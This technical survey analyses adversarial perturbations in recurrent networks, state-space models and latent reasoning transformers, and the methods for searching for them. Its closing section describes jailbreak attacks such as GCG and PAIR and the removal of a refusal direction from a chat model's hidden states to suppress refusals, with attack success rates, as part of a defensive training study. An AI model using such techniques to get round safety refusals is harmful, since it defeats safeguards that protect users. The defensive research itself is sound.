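Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the state at step $k$ and leaves all the inputs alone. The state at a later step $t$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_{k+1}\,\delta, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

Each $J_i$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) studied this product in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* for a network with the update $h_t = W\varphi(h_{t-1}) + W_{\text{in}}x_t + b$, where φ is a function such as tanh. For this network, each $J_i$ is $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\varphi'(h_{i-1}))$.

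Training sends gradients backwards through the same product of Jacobians that carries a perturbation forwards. If the product shrinks towards zero, a perturbation of an early state fades before the end of the sequence, and the gradient needed to learn from early inputs fades before it reaches them. If the product grows, both can explode.

The largest singular value and the spectral radius help to show whether a perturbation fades or grows. According to *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), gradients vanish if the largest singular value of $W$, multiplied by the steepest slope of φ, is below 1, because each step then shrinks every perturbation. Gradients explode if the spectral radius of the Jacobian (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is above 1. For a linear model with constant coefficients, a spectral radius below 1 guarantees that every perturbation eventually fades.

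It can still grow first. Take the update matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a perturbation of 0.1 in the second coordinate changes the first by 0.4 after one step. The change is still 0.4 after two steps and falls to 0.008 by the tenth. If the sequence ends after two steps, the model's output depends on the state while the change in the first coordinate is still at its peak.

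In a nonlinear network, the Jacobians change with the input and the state. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) therefore treats them as random matrices and uses the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth rate per step of a small perturbation. The network is stable if this exponent is negative and chaotic if it is positive. If the exponent is near zero, the network is marginal, and perturbations neither fade nor grow much.

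### Ten steps of a one-number model

A model with a single number as its state makes the effect of timing easy to see. Let

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t$$

run for ten steps, and let an adversary make pushes of at most 0.1. Pushing every input moves the last state by at most $0.1 \times 0.2 \times (1 + a + \dots + a^9)$. Pushing the state itself at every step removes the factor 0.2. A single push on the first state leaves $0.1\,a^9$ at the end.

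| $a$ | Every input pushed | Every state pushed | Only the first state pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.651 | 0.039 |
| 1.1 | 0.319 | 1.594 | 0.236 |

State pushes are five times as effective as input pushes in every row only because the input is multiplied by 0.2. An adversary who could push the inputs by 0.5 would do exactly as well as one who pushes the state.

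The effect of a perturbation depends strongly on when it occurs. When $a$ is 0.5, perturbing the last state has about 500 times the effect of an equal perturbation to the first, so an experiment that perturbed only the first state would make the model look almost perfectly robust. When $a$ is 1.1, perturbing the first state does the most damage.

The results also depend on whether the budget applies to each step or to the whole sequence. After 100 steps with a limit per step, the largest effect of state pushes is still 0.200 for $a = 0.5$, but 1.000 for $a = 0.9$ and roughly 13,800 for $a = 1.1$.

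With a shared budget, the adversary can divide the total perturbation among the ten states to do the most damage. Ten pushes of 0.1 have a total Euclidean length of 0.316. If the adversary can divide that length freely, the largest effects for the three values of $a$ in the table are 0.365, 0.680 and 1.651. The first is nearly double the table's figure for $a = 0.5$, because early pushes have mostly decayed by the end and the adversary can now make the later ones larger. The other two are only slightly higher than in the table. A robustness figure for a recurrent model therefore means little without the sequence length, the perturbed steps and the kind of budget.

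For stable models, the effect of a per-step budget has a ceiling. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, consider updates that shrink the distance between any two states by a factor λ < 1 and change the state by at most κ times a change in the input. However long the sequence is, the last state moves by at most

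$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\lambda} \times \text{the largest push on any input}$$

In the one-number model, κ is 0.2 and λ is $a$, so the ceilings are 0.04 for $a = 0.5$ and 0.2 for $a = 0.9$. Liu and colleagues turn such a ceiling into a robustness certificate for a classifier.

The linear model leaves out thresholds. For example, the state $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ settles near 0.96 from a positive start and near −0.96 from a negative one. If it starts at 0.05, a push of −0.1 makes it settle at the negative value instead, a final difference of about 1.9. The same push after the state has settled almost disappears within two steps. Pascanu and colleagues describe this as crossing the boundary between two basins of attraction, the regions from which the state moves to one resting point or the other. A model that has to remember whether the word "not" has appeared needs something like these two basins,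 and it is presumably most vulnerable while the state is still close to the boundary.

### What the gates of an LSTM change

At each step an LSTM multiplies its old cell state by the forget gate $f_t$. With the gates held fixed, the Jacobian of the cell state is $\mathrm{diag}(f_t)$, as *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Each entry of the cell state therefore has its own coefficient $a$, which the forget gate sets at every step. If every forget gate stays below some value smaller than 1, a perturbation shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The same paper warns that gates often come very close to 1 in tasks that need long memory, including language modelling.

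However, the diagonal matrix is only part of the full Jacobian. The cell state also determines the output state, which feeds into all the gates at the next step. Suppose a memory cell holds the value 3 and a perturbation lowers its forget gate from 0.9 to 0.8. The cell loses an extra 0.3, and would lose an extra 0.6 if it held 6. So the size of the error depends on the stored value, unlike in the one-number model.

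Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, account for these extra paths and give conditions under which an LSTM is stable over blocks of several steps. The conditions are strict and leave very little recurrence outside the cell state. If the largest forget-gate value is 0.9, the absolute weights from the previous output state to any one forget gate must sum to less than 0.01. The limit is 0.025 for the new memory content and 0.1 for the input and output gates.

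Miller and Hardt imposed stability on trained architectures to measure how it affected performance. Simple recurrent networks performed almost as well with the constraint as without it on four tasks. Stable LSTMs predicted music equally well but were slightly worse at labelling words in flight queries, where the F1 score fell from 95.1 to 94.6. They were clearly worse at language modelling, where perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, rose from 95.7 to 113.2. The loss in a character-level task rose from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character. Miller and Hardt did not retune the training settings for the stable models, so the true drop in performance may be smaller. They also did not attack any of the models, so their results do not show how much stability protects against attacks.

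Part of the price is unavoidable. If a model is stable in this sense, one can discard all but the last $k$ inputs and still get nearly the same state. Miller and Hardt prove that the error is at most η when

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\!\left(\frac{L_x B_x}{(1-\lambda)\,\eta}\right)$$

where $L_x$ limits the effect of an input on the state and $B_x$ limits the size of the inputs. In the one-number model, with inputs of size at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, six inputs are enough for $a = 0.5$ and 51 for $a = 0.9$. The same contraction that removes an early perturbation also removes an early "not". Pascanu and colleagues had raised this objection to penalties that keep the spectral radius below 1, and *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (2020) likewise finds that the forget gate is the main influence on an LSTM's memory.

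There is some direct evidence that forgetting repairs a disturbed state. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and carries an LSTM-style cell between repeats. After a rotation disturbed the model, the gap between the disturbed and clean cells shrank in every training run with a forget gate and grew in every run without one. But the models with a forget gate returned to correct computation in 38% to 97% of cases, depending on the run, and in at most 14.5% of cases after a larger rotation of one radian.

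### State-space models under adversarial training

A state-space model updates its hidden state $h_t$ linearly, with coefficients $A_t$ and $B_t$, and then outputs $y_t = C_t h_t$. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked whether adversarial training works on such models in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*. They compared three models that have fixed coefficients (S4, DSS and S5) with Mamba, whose coefficients depend on the input, and Mega, which combines fixed coefficients with attention.

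Fixed coefficients limit what training can do. In a one-number version, a constant push μ on every input changes the output at step $k$ by

$$\mu\, C B\,(1 + A + \dots + A^{k-1})$$

whatever the clean input was. The layer can't tell the perturbation from the signal, so training can suppress the perturbation only by also suppressing any signal with the same shape. Qi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected squared change in the output. The bound is proportional to the square of the average push and increases with the length of the sequence, and they conclude that errors inevitably accumulate.

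That conclusion is too strong. An adversary can choose pushes that average to zero, which makes the lower bound zero. The coefficients don't vary with the input, but training can change them to reduce the bound, although this may also weaken the clean signal. In a full model, nonlinear layers follow each state-space layer and can affect the perturbation and the signal differently.

Mamba avoids the fixed bound because it computes its coefficients from the input. Qi and colleagues argue that its error could instead explode. Mamba computes a step size Δ for each token, and they claim that the input coefficient $\bar B$ goes to infinity as Δ goes to zero. But their own formula gives the opposite result. With a single number as the state,

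$$\bar B = \frac{e^{\Delta A} - 1}{A}\, B$$

which goes to zero. For $A = -1$, $B = 1$ and Δ = 0.01, it is about 0.00995.

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) reaches a different conclusion from Qi and colleagues. It proves that small changes to a Mamba block's state and input do not grow exponentially over time. This is plausible because the factor $e^{\Delta A}$ that multiplies the old state is below 1 when $A$ is negative. But the theorem doesn't rule out a large error at a single step. An input perturbation changes Mamba's coefficients as well as the signal they multiply, and some texts can make a Mamba model overwrite its state.

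Qi and colleagues had the models classify images fed in one pixel at a time, so each CIFAR-10 photograph became a sequence of 1,024 steps. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 0.031. One training method used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step on the perturbation and then returns it to the allowed set. The other, TRADES, adds a penalty when the outputs on clean and perturbed images differ. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each model's best checkpoint. AutoAttack is a stronger test that combines four attacks.

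| Model | Clean, ordinary training (%) | Clean, PGD training (%) | Under PGD, PGD training (%) | Under AutoAttack, PGD training (%) | Under AutoAttack, TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.78 | 64.67 | 36.19 | 30.90 | 30.55 |
| DSS | 76.03 | 64.92 | 37.31 | 31.65 | 32.55 |
| S5 | 70.32 | 53.93 | 31.49 | 28.89 | 26.56 |
| Mega | 79.08 | 72.54 | 40.53 | 25.79 | 37.50 |
| Mamba | 72.59 | 58.69 | 35.98 | 33.07 | 29.87 |

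After ordinary training, no model classified more than 0.5% of the images correctly under the PGD attack. Adversarial training improved this accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best trade-off, but its benefit depends on the dataset, the training method and the attack. Mega, which uses attention, has the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack reverses the ranking of the PGD-trained models, putting Mega last and Mamba first. Mega leads under AutoAttack after training with TRADES or with either of two faster methods, FreeAT and YOPO. On handwritten digits, though, TRADES-trained Mega classified only 11.09% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 89.01% for S4.

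Attention also led to robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images. Mega's accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.53% in epoch 39 of 180, then fell to 30.68%. Qi and colleagues traced this to attention by measuring the difference between the vectors for clean and perturbed images before and after the attention step. After PGD training, attention reduced this difference by more than 90% on training images but by only about 60% on test images.

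Qi and colleagues also measured the state-space components, all of which increased the difference between clean and perturbed representations. The increase was more than fortyfold in Mamba after TRADES training. They take this as confirmation that errors explode. But Mamba's accuracy under AutoAttack after the same training was 29.87%, close to S4's 30.55%, so the later layers must have removed much of the difference. This makes a large change in one hidden vector poor evidence of a large change in the output.

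If attention helps by rescaling the output of the state-space layer, a simpler component might do the same job. Qi and colleagues tried

$$y_k \leftarrow \varphi(L_1 y_k) \circ y_k + \varphi(L_2 y_k)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are learned linear maps. With TRADES and the ReLU function as φ, this raised DSS's clean accuracy from 65.08% to 69.39% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.55% to 37.56%, about the same as Mega's. It also avoided the late collapse. With PGD training, though, the same module improved accuracy under PGD and lowered it under AutoAttack, from 31.65% to 28.48%.

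The digit experiments show that testing a model only with the attack used in training can be misleading. PGD-trained S4 classified 99.92% of digits correctly under the PGD attack, 53.26% without an attack and 0.26% under AutoAttack. A model that does better on attacked images than on clean ones has probably learned to recognise the attack.

### The spectral radius of a forecaster

Forecasting adds a second recurrence, because the model may feed its own predictions back as inputs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analyse SpaceTime, a state-space forecaster with an encoder that reads the last ℓ values of a series and a decoder that produces the next $h$ values. If each part has one layer and the feed-forward networks change nothing, the whole model is a matrix $H$ that maps inputs to forecasts:

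$$H_{ij} = F M^i \sum_{s=0}^{\ell-1-j} D^{\,\ell-1-j-s} E\, C A^{s} B, \qquad M = D + EK$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ belong to the encoder, and $D$, $E$ and $F$ belong to the decoder. $K$ feeds predictions back into the decoder, which turns its update matrix $D$ into the closed-loop matrix $M$. For perturbations of the whole input with Euclidean length at most 1, the size of the worst possible change in the forecast is exactly the largest singular value of $H$. The corresponding singular vector is the worst perturbation, so no search is needed to find it.

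In the formula, $A$ and $D$ are raised to powers that increase with the input length ℓ, so the error can grow exponentially with ℓ if either matrix has a spectral radius above 1. The closed-loop matrix $M$ is raised to a power that increases with the forecast step. If its spectral radius is above 1, a perturbation can grow exponentially as the model forecasts further ahead, even when the encoder is stable.

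Anand and Pappas tested this with small linear predictors of a noisy sine wave, training a new one for each input length or horizon. The error under attack rose steadily with both. This fits the theory but doesn't really test the claim about exponential growth. When they varied the input length, the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder was stable. The error can still rise because a longer input gives the adversary more values to perturb. When they varied the horizon, the closed-loop radius was between 0.998 and 1.003. At 1.003, a perturbation grows by only about 3% in ten steps, and a longer forecast has a larger total error anyway because it contains more values.

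They also trained full SpaceTime models against an adversary whose changes had to evade an anomaly detector. The gains on three public datasets were small and mostly had little to do with robustness. For daily births in the US, the mean absolute error under attack fell from 380.3 to 367.2, but the clean error fell by almost the same amount, from 379.1 to 366.1. For river flow, both errors fell, but the gap between them grew from 1.44 to 2.75. San Francisco traffic was the only dataset where the error under attack fell, by about 5%, without an improvement on clean data.

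The attack used in these tests was probably too weak as well. Anand and Pappas devised another attack that needs no gradients and multiplies the whole input by a factor chosen to stay under a detector's threshold. On the births data, it caused an error of 922.4 in the models without adversarial training, compared with 379.5 for projected gradient descent facing the same kind of detector.

### Transformers that reason in latent tokens

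Some recent transformers also carry a state through repeated updates. A latent reasoning model, for example, reasons in a short series of continuous vectors, often around ten, instead of in words. It computes each of these latent tokens from the question and the earlier latent tokens, and then gives its answer. Every step can still attend directly to the question, so the latent tokens, unlike an LSTM's state, are not a bottleneck.

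Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested eight such models, five for text and three for images. They perturbed the inputs and observed how the latent tokens changed. They did not search for the worst perturbation of the latent tokens themselves, so the study doesn't measure robustness to such perturbations.

The text attack used GCG to choose a five-token prefix that made the model answer a maths problem wrongly. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of all five latent reasoning models fell below 5%. Two models that reason in words lost much less accuracy, falling from 40.67% to 25.33% and from 77.33% to 61.44%.

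The comparison is not entirely fair. Two of the latent reasoning models use GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, while the models that reason in words have over a billion. The attack may also work less well on models that reason in words, because gradients pass easily through a few continuous vectors but not through sampled words.

A test that doesn't use gradients avoids the second problem. Chen and colleagues put irrelevant facts such as "A week has 7 days" before each question. The latent reasoning model CoLaR still correctly answered 32% of the GSM8K questions it had previously got right, compared with 86% for the word-based model it was built on. The difference was much smaller for CODI, another latent reasoning model, at 64% compared with 73%.

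Chen and colleagues tested whether the attack worked through the latent tokens by swapping those tokens between the clean and attacked versions of the same question.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Five-token attack (%) | Clean question, attacked latent tokens (%) | Attacked question, clean latent tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 56.00 | 3.89 | 33.00 | 25.67 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67 | 0.89 | 10.67 | 23.67 |
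| PCCoT | 48.33 | 1.11 | 25.00 | 30.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 25.33 |
| RoT | 24.33 | 4.22 | 23.67 | 1.00 |

In CoLaR, the perturbation affects the answer almost entirely through the latent tokens. Swapping in attacked latent tokens ruins the answer to a clean question, and swapping in clean ones almost completely repairs the answer to an attacked question. In RoT, these swaps make hardly any difference, so the perturbation must reach the answer by another route, presumably through attention to the question. The other three models fall between CoLaR and RoT.

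How far the latent tokens moved was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues measured the movement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For CODI on GSM8K, the similarity between clean and attacked latent tokens was 0.76 with the optimised prefixes and 0.63 with the irrelevant facts, although the optimised prefixes reduced accuracy far more.

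The latent tokens of the three image models barely changed under attack, even though changes of at most 4/255 per pixel reduced the models' accuracy on V*, a test of visual search, from 70–73% to 0.33–6.33%. The ordinary vision-language model on which all three were built fell from 42% to 8.67%. On another benchmark, MMVP, SkiLa's latent tokens were about as similar between clean and attacked images (0.978) as between different questions (0.980). LVR, which had the lowest accuracy on V* under attack, scored 72% on the clean images whether it used its own latent tokens, those from attacked images or vectors of zeros. Making its latent tokens more robust would therefore not protect its answers on that test.

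## Searching for the worst-case perturbation

For a linear forecaster, a singular vector gives the worst perturbation exactly. Deep models have no such formula, and Miyato and colleagues call finding their exact worst perturbation intractable. In practice, a program tries a series of perturbations and keeps the most damaging one.

The loss at the perturbation found by the search is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the search may have missed a worse perturbation. If an attack breaks 20% of the test examples, the true share of vulnerable examples is at least 20%. Training can reduce the loss that the search finds either by making the model more robust or by making it harder to search, and the two look the same during training.

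Researchers usually measure the compute a search needs in passes through the model. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes gradients by working back from the output. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch.

### One linearised step

The cheapest search assumes that the loss is linear within the budget. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings $s$, then

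$$L(s+r) \approx L(s) + g \cdot r, \qquad r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Among all vectors of length ε, this $r$ makes the product $g \cdot r$ largest, and the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If the budget limits each coordinate separately, the same reasoning gives $r = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. The rule also works for a hidden state, with $h$ in place of $s$.

The backward pass on the clean text can produce both $g$ and the gradients for the weights. Training then needs only one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass, both on the perturbed text, which roughly doubles the training time.

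The linearised step can miss the worst-case perturbation when the loss curves. Suppose that moving a distance $r$ along the gradient changes the loss by $r - 2r^2$. With a budget of 1, the linearised step goes to $r = 1$, where the loss is 1 lower than on the clean text. The worst point on that line is at $r = 0.25$, where the loss is 0.125 higher. The model would learn nothing from training on the harmless perturbation at $r = 1$. It could even learn to curve its loss this way, since that lowers the loss at the linearised step without removing the damage from smaller perturbations.

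### Power iteration for virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the model's output most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions on clean and perturbed text:

$$D(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s+r)\,\big]$$

The divergence is zero at $r = 0$ and never negative, so $r = 0$ is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, so the linearised step can't start from that point, and the worst direction depends on the curvature instead. For small perturbations, $D(r) \approx \tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at zero. The worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

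For a model with a thousand embedding numbers, $H$ would have a million entries, so it is better not to compute it in full. Power iteration avoids this by starting from a random vector $d$ and repeatedly replacing it with $Hd$, scaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches $d$ most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. $Hd$ can be approximated up to scale without computing $H$, because the gradient of $D$ at a small distance along $d$ is approximately proportional to $Hd$.

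Take $H = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The quadratic form $d^\top H d$ is 2.08, and its maximum over vectors of length 1 is 4. One iteration gives

$$Hd = (2.4,\ 0.8), \qquad \frac{Hd}{\|Hd\|} \approx (0.949,\ 0.316)$$

which raises the quadratic form to 3.70. A second iteration raises it to 3.98.

Miyato and colleagues use a single iteration, which requires one forward and one backward pass before the pass on the perturbed text. This is enough for a film-review classifier with two labels. Its output is a single probability, so to second order the divergence depends only on the perturbation's component along the gradient of that probability. $H$ then has one nonzero eigenvalue, and one iteration finds its eigenvector from almost any starting vector. With $K$ labels, $H$ has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues.

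A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its matrix can have far more nonzero eigenvalues, and a single iteration may achieve very little. Suppose the embeddings have 61,000 numbers, and the matrix has one eigenvalue of 4 and the rest are 1. If the starting vector has equal components along every eigenvector, one iteration raises the quadratic form only from 1.00005 to 1.0008. More iterations would fix this, but each one requires a forward and a backward pass.

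The quadratic approximation also treats $r$ and $-r$ as equally damaging. The actual divergence can differ between them when ε is not small, and the random start determines which one the search returns. Trying both would take one more forward pass.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD replaces the single long step with several short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. For a budget on Euclidean length, the update is

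$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(v) = v \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the current δ and α is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ leaves a vector alone if it is within the budget and otherwise shortens it to length ε. If the budget limits each coordinate, the projection clips each one.

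In the curved one-dimensional example, steps of 0.05 would climb to the peak at 0.25 that the linearised step jumped over. But short steps take longer where the path is simple. In the two-dimensional example, with ε = 1, a PGD step of size 0.5 from (0.6, 0.8) raises the quadratic form to 2.67, compared with 3.70 for the power iteration. PGD becomes power iteration when the step is so long that the projected point depends only on the gradient's direction.

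The step size and number of steps determine how far the search can travel. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran embedding-space adversarial training with ten steps of 0.005 and a budget of 0.05. Starting from zero, the search uses the full budget only if all ten steps point the same way. Their latent adversarial training used eight steps of ε/5 from a random start. These steps total 1.6ε, which is enough to get from the centre of the allowed ball to its edge but not from one side to the other.

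Gradient steps can also stop at a minor peak. The usual remedy is to restart the search from random points inside the ball and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. If one start in ten leads to the highest peak, ten restarts still miss it 35% of the time, and getting the chance of a miss below 1% takes 44. For a narrow peak in thousands of dimensions, the share of successful starts may be so small that no practical number of restarts helps. One example is a trigger that leaves the loss flat until the perturbation crosses a threshold.

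Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass. He et al. estimate that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of all the computation in latent adversarial training. The backward passes take somewhat less computation than they do for embedding perturbations, because they can stop at the perturbed layer. The estimate includes a full forward pass for every step, but the layers below the perturbation compute the same thing each time, so storing their output could also reduce the computation.

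### Reusing gradients and perturbations

A multi-step search normally discards every perturbation except the last. FreeLB (2019) also uses the intermediate ones to update the weights, which makes each batch act like several, though some of these perturbations are weak because they come from early in the search. *ARCH* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports that FreeLB still needs as many passes as an ordinary search, with $S$ steps adding $S$ forward and $S$ backward passes.

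ARCH does reduce the number. It stores each example's perturbation and computes a new one only every $T_c$ epochs, an epoch being one run through the training data. When it does, it averages the stored perturbation with the new one. The average cost per batch is

$$2 + \frac{S-1}{T_c} \ \text{forward passes}, \qquad 1 + \frac{S}{T_c} \ \text{backward passes}$$

With ten steps and a new search every 20 epochs, ARCH averages 2.45 forward and 1.5 backward passes per batch, compared with 11 of each for a method that searches on every batch. Zuo and colleagues cut training time by about 70% on a small translation dataset and about 50% on a sentiment task. On a large translation dataset, ARCH took 176 GPU-hours, while SMART, which searches on every batch, took 576.

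The stored perturbations become outdated, so by the end of a 20-epoch interval the model is training against weaknesses it had 19 epochs earlier. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that such perturbations may not be strong attacks, and say they aim for accuracy on clean text.

Translation quality depended little on finding the worst-case perturbation. Storing perturbations for 4.5 million sentence pairs would take about 100 gigabytes, so the researchers stored only a fraction and built the rest from averages over similar sentences, using the same vector for every word in a sentence. These crude vectors can hardly be close to the worst case, yet translation quality held up even when the researchers stored only 1% of the perturbations.

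Zuo and colleagues found that optimised perturbations improved only slightly on random noise. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the average score was 81.5 for plain fine-tuning, 83.7 for a method that adds random noise, and 83.8 and 84.5 for SMART and ARCH, which optimise the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues had found a much larger advantage with LSTMs. Zuo and colleagues also tested robustness on Adversarial NLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool earlier models, and all four methods scored between 48.4% and 49.2%. Those problems were not optimised against the models under test, so the scores are weak evidence about the worst case within a budget.

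Another way to save passes is to train a second network to produce the perturbations. Movahedi and Shakery (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models*, used a single-layer LSTM that takes the text as input and outputs a perturbation $r_t$ for each word embedding $x_t$. Each batch updates the language model's weights to lower the loss and the generator's to raise it. This added about 20% to the training time.

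In place of a projection, Movahedi and Shakery added a penalty on perturbations that are too long:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\ \|r_t\|_2 - \alpha\|x_t\|_2\big)$$

Here α sets the limit on the perturbation's size as a fraction of the embedding's norm. Because the limit grows with the embedding, the model gains nothing by enlarging its embeddings. But the limit is soft, so the generator may exceed it whenever the extra loss outweighs the penalty. The generator also has to handle every text with one set of weights, so it will probably miss weaknesses particular to a single example.

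Perplexity on clean text fell from 57.3 to 55.5 on one standard corpus and from 65.8 to 62.7 on another. Movahedi and Shakery did not attack the trained models, so it is unknown how close the generator came to the worst case. Other methods for recurrent networks don't add a vector but search greedily over dropout masks, the sets of units switched off during training.

### Perturbing a recurrent model as it reads

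All the gradient methods above need the complete text before they can perturb the first word, because the loss depends on everything that follows. An attacker who alters live speech or sensor readings doesn't have the complete sequence. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) presents an attack that needs only the current input and hidden state.

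They choose a function $V(h)$ that is larger the further the state is from the region that gives the right label. If the model updates its state by $f(h, x)$, a small push $d$ on the input changes $V$ by approximately $\nabla V^\top (\partial f/\partial x)\, d$. With a limit of α on each coordinate, the push that raises $V$ most is

$$d = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla V\right)$$

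The attack computes one such push per time step, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to sequence length. To perturb the hidden state directly, one would drop the factor $\partial f/\partial x$ and push along the sign of $\nabla V$.

This is a greedy method, and it fails when a push that helps now does harm later. Take a linear model with a state of two numbers, where the adversary wants to raise the first number after two steps:

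$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} x_t$$

When each push is limited to 0.1, the greedy adversary pushes up at both steps. The first push immediately raises the first number by 0.1, but it also lowers the second number, which feeds back into the first with a factor of 2. After two steps, the first number is 0.05 lower than it would be without an attack. An adversary who looked ahead would push down and then up, raising the first number by 0.25.

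Deka and colleagues compared their greedy method with an optimal-control solver, which plans over the whole sequence. In one example, on a small network that classifies sine waves by their period, both attacks changed the label with more than 94% confidence. The greedy perturbations changed sign at about the same moments as the planned ones. A single example with a two-dimensional state is weak evidence that greedy attacks are generally almost as effective as planned ones.

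The method was clearly effective on larger tasks. A simple recurrent network that read images of handwritten digits row by row was 96% accurate without an attack, 61% accurate when each pixel could change by at most 0.05, and 13% accurate when the limit was 0.2. In a test on motion-sensor data, the attack changed the predicted activity for every sitting or standing sequence and for 85% to 89% of walking sequences, but for only 21% of lying-down sequences. The network may be robust on lying-down sequences, or the greedy search may have missed changes that would alter the prediction.

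### Removing the refusal direction

Some researchers use knowledge of the model to choose a hidden-layer perturbation without a search. In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream strongly affects whether the model refuses a request. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) use this direction as the perturbation in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*.

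They first run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. At each layer ℓ, they take the residual vector at the last token of each request and compute the difference between the two averages:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, h^{(\ell)} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, h^{(\ell)}$$

During training, they subtract $r^{(\ell)}$ from the hidden states of harmful requests about half of the time and train the model to refuse anyway, so it must rely on other evidence that the request is harmful. They also train on harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Because the weights change, they recompute the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

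The test-time attack differs slightly from the subtraction used in training. It replaces a request's whole component along the refusal direction with the average for harmless requests. Suppose that component averages 1 on harmless requests and 5 on harmful ones. If a harmful request has a component of 7, the attack sets it to 1, while the training subtraction lowers it by 4, the difference between the averages, to 3. The attack therefore makes all requests look equally harmless along this direction, while the subtraction only makes the average harmful request match the average harmless one.

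Yu and colleagues give two reasons to expect protection against ordinary jailbreaks. First, four kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR, moved the hidden states of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Second, when they reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the successful attacks stopped working. This is good evidence that these attacks depended on suppressing the refusal direction in the original models, but attacks on a retrained model may not depend on it.

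They also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but their test is far too weak to show this. At each layer, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and ranked all 100 by how much they made the model prefer a compliant answer. They conclude that the directions from the last few layers come close to the worst case. They did not run PGD or any other optimised search, so it is unknown how close the direction at any layer comes to even the strongest perturbation a search could find.

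Random vectors are easy to beat in so many dimensions. The residual vectors of Llama-3-8B, one of the three models, have 4,096 dimensions, so the best of 99 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the gradient. If the loss is close to linear, a direction could outrank all 99 with little more than 4% of the worst perturbation's effect.

Yu and colleagues call the ranking score a measure of safety, but they write it as the log-probability of refusing divided by the log-probability of complying. Both are negative, so the score rises as refusal becomes less likely. They presumably meant the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

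The results of the training are better than the argument for it. The table shows the number of passes per training step and the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three automatic graders. The R2D2 method trains on token attacks generated with GCG.

| Training method | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Refusal direction removed (%) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | – | – |
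| Refusal examples only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 2,566 | 6 |
| Embedding perturbations | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 11 | 11 |
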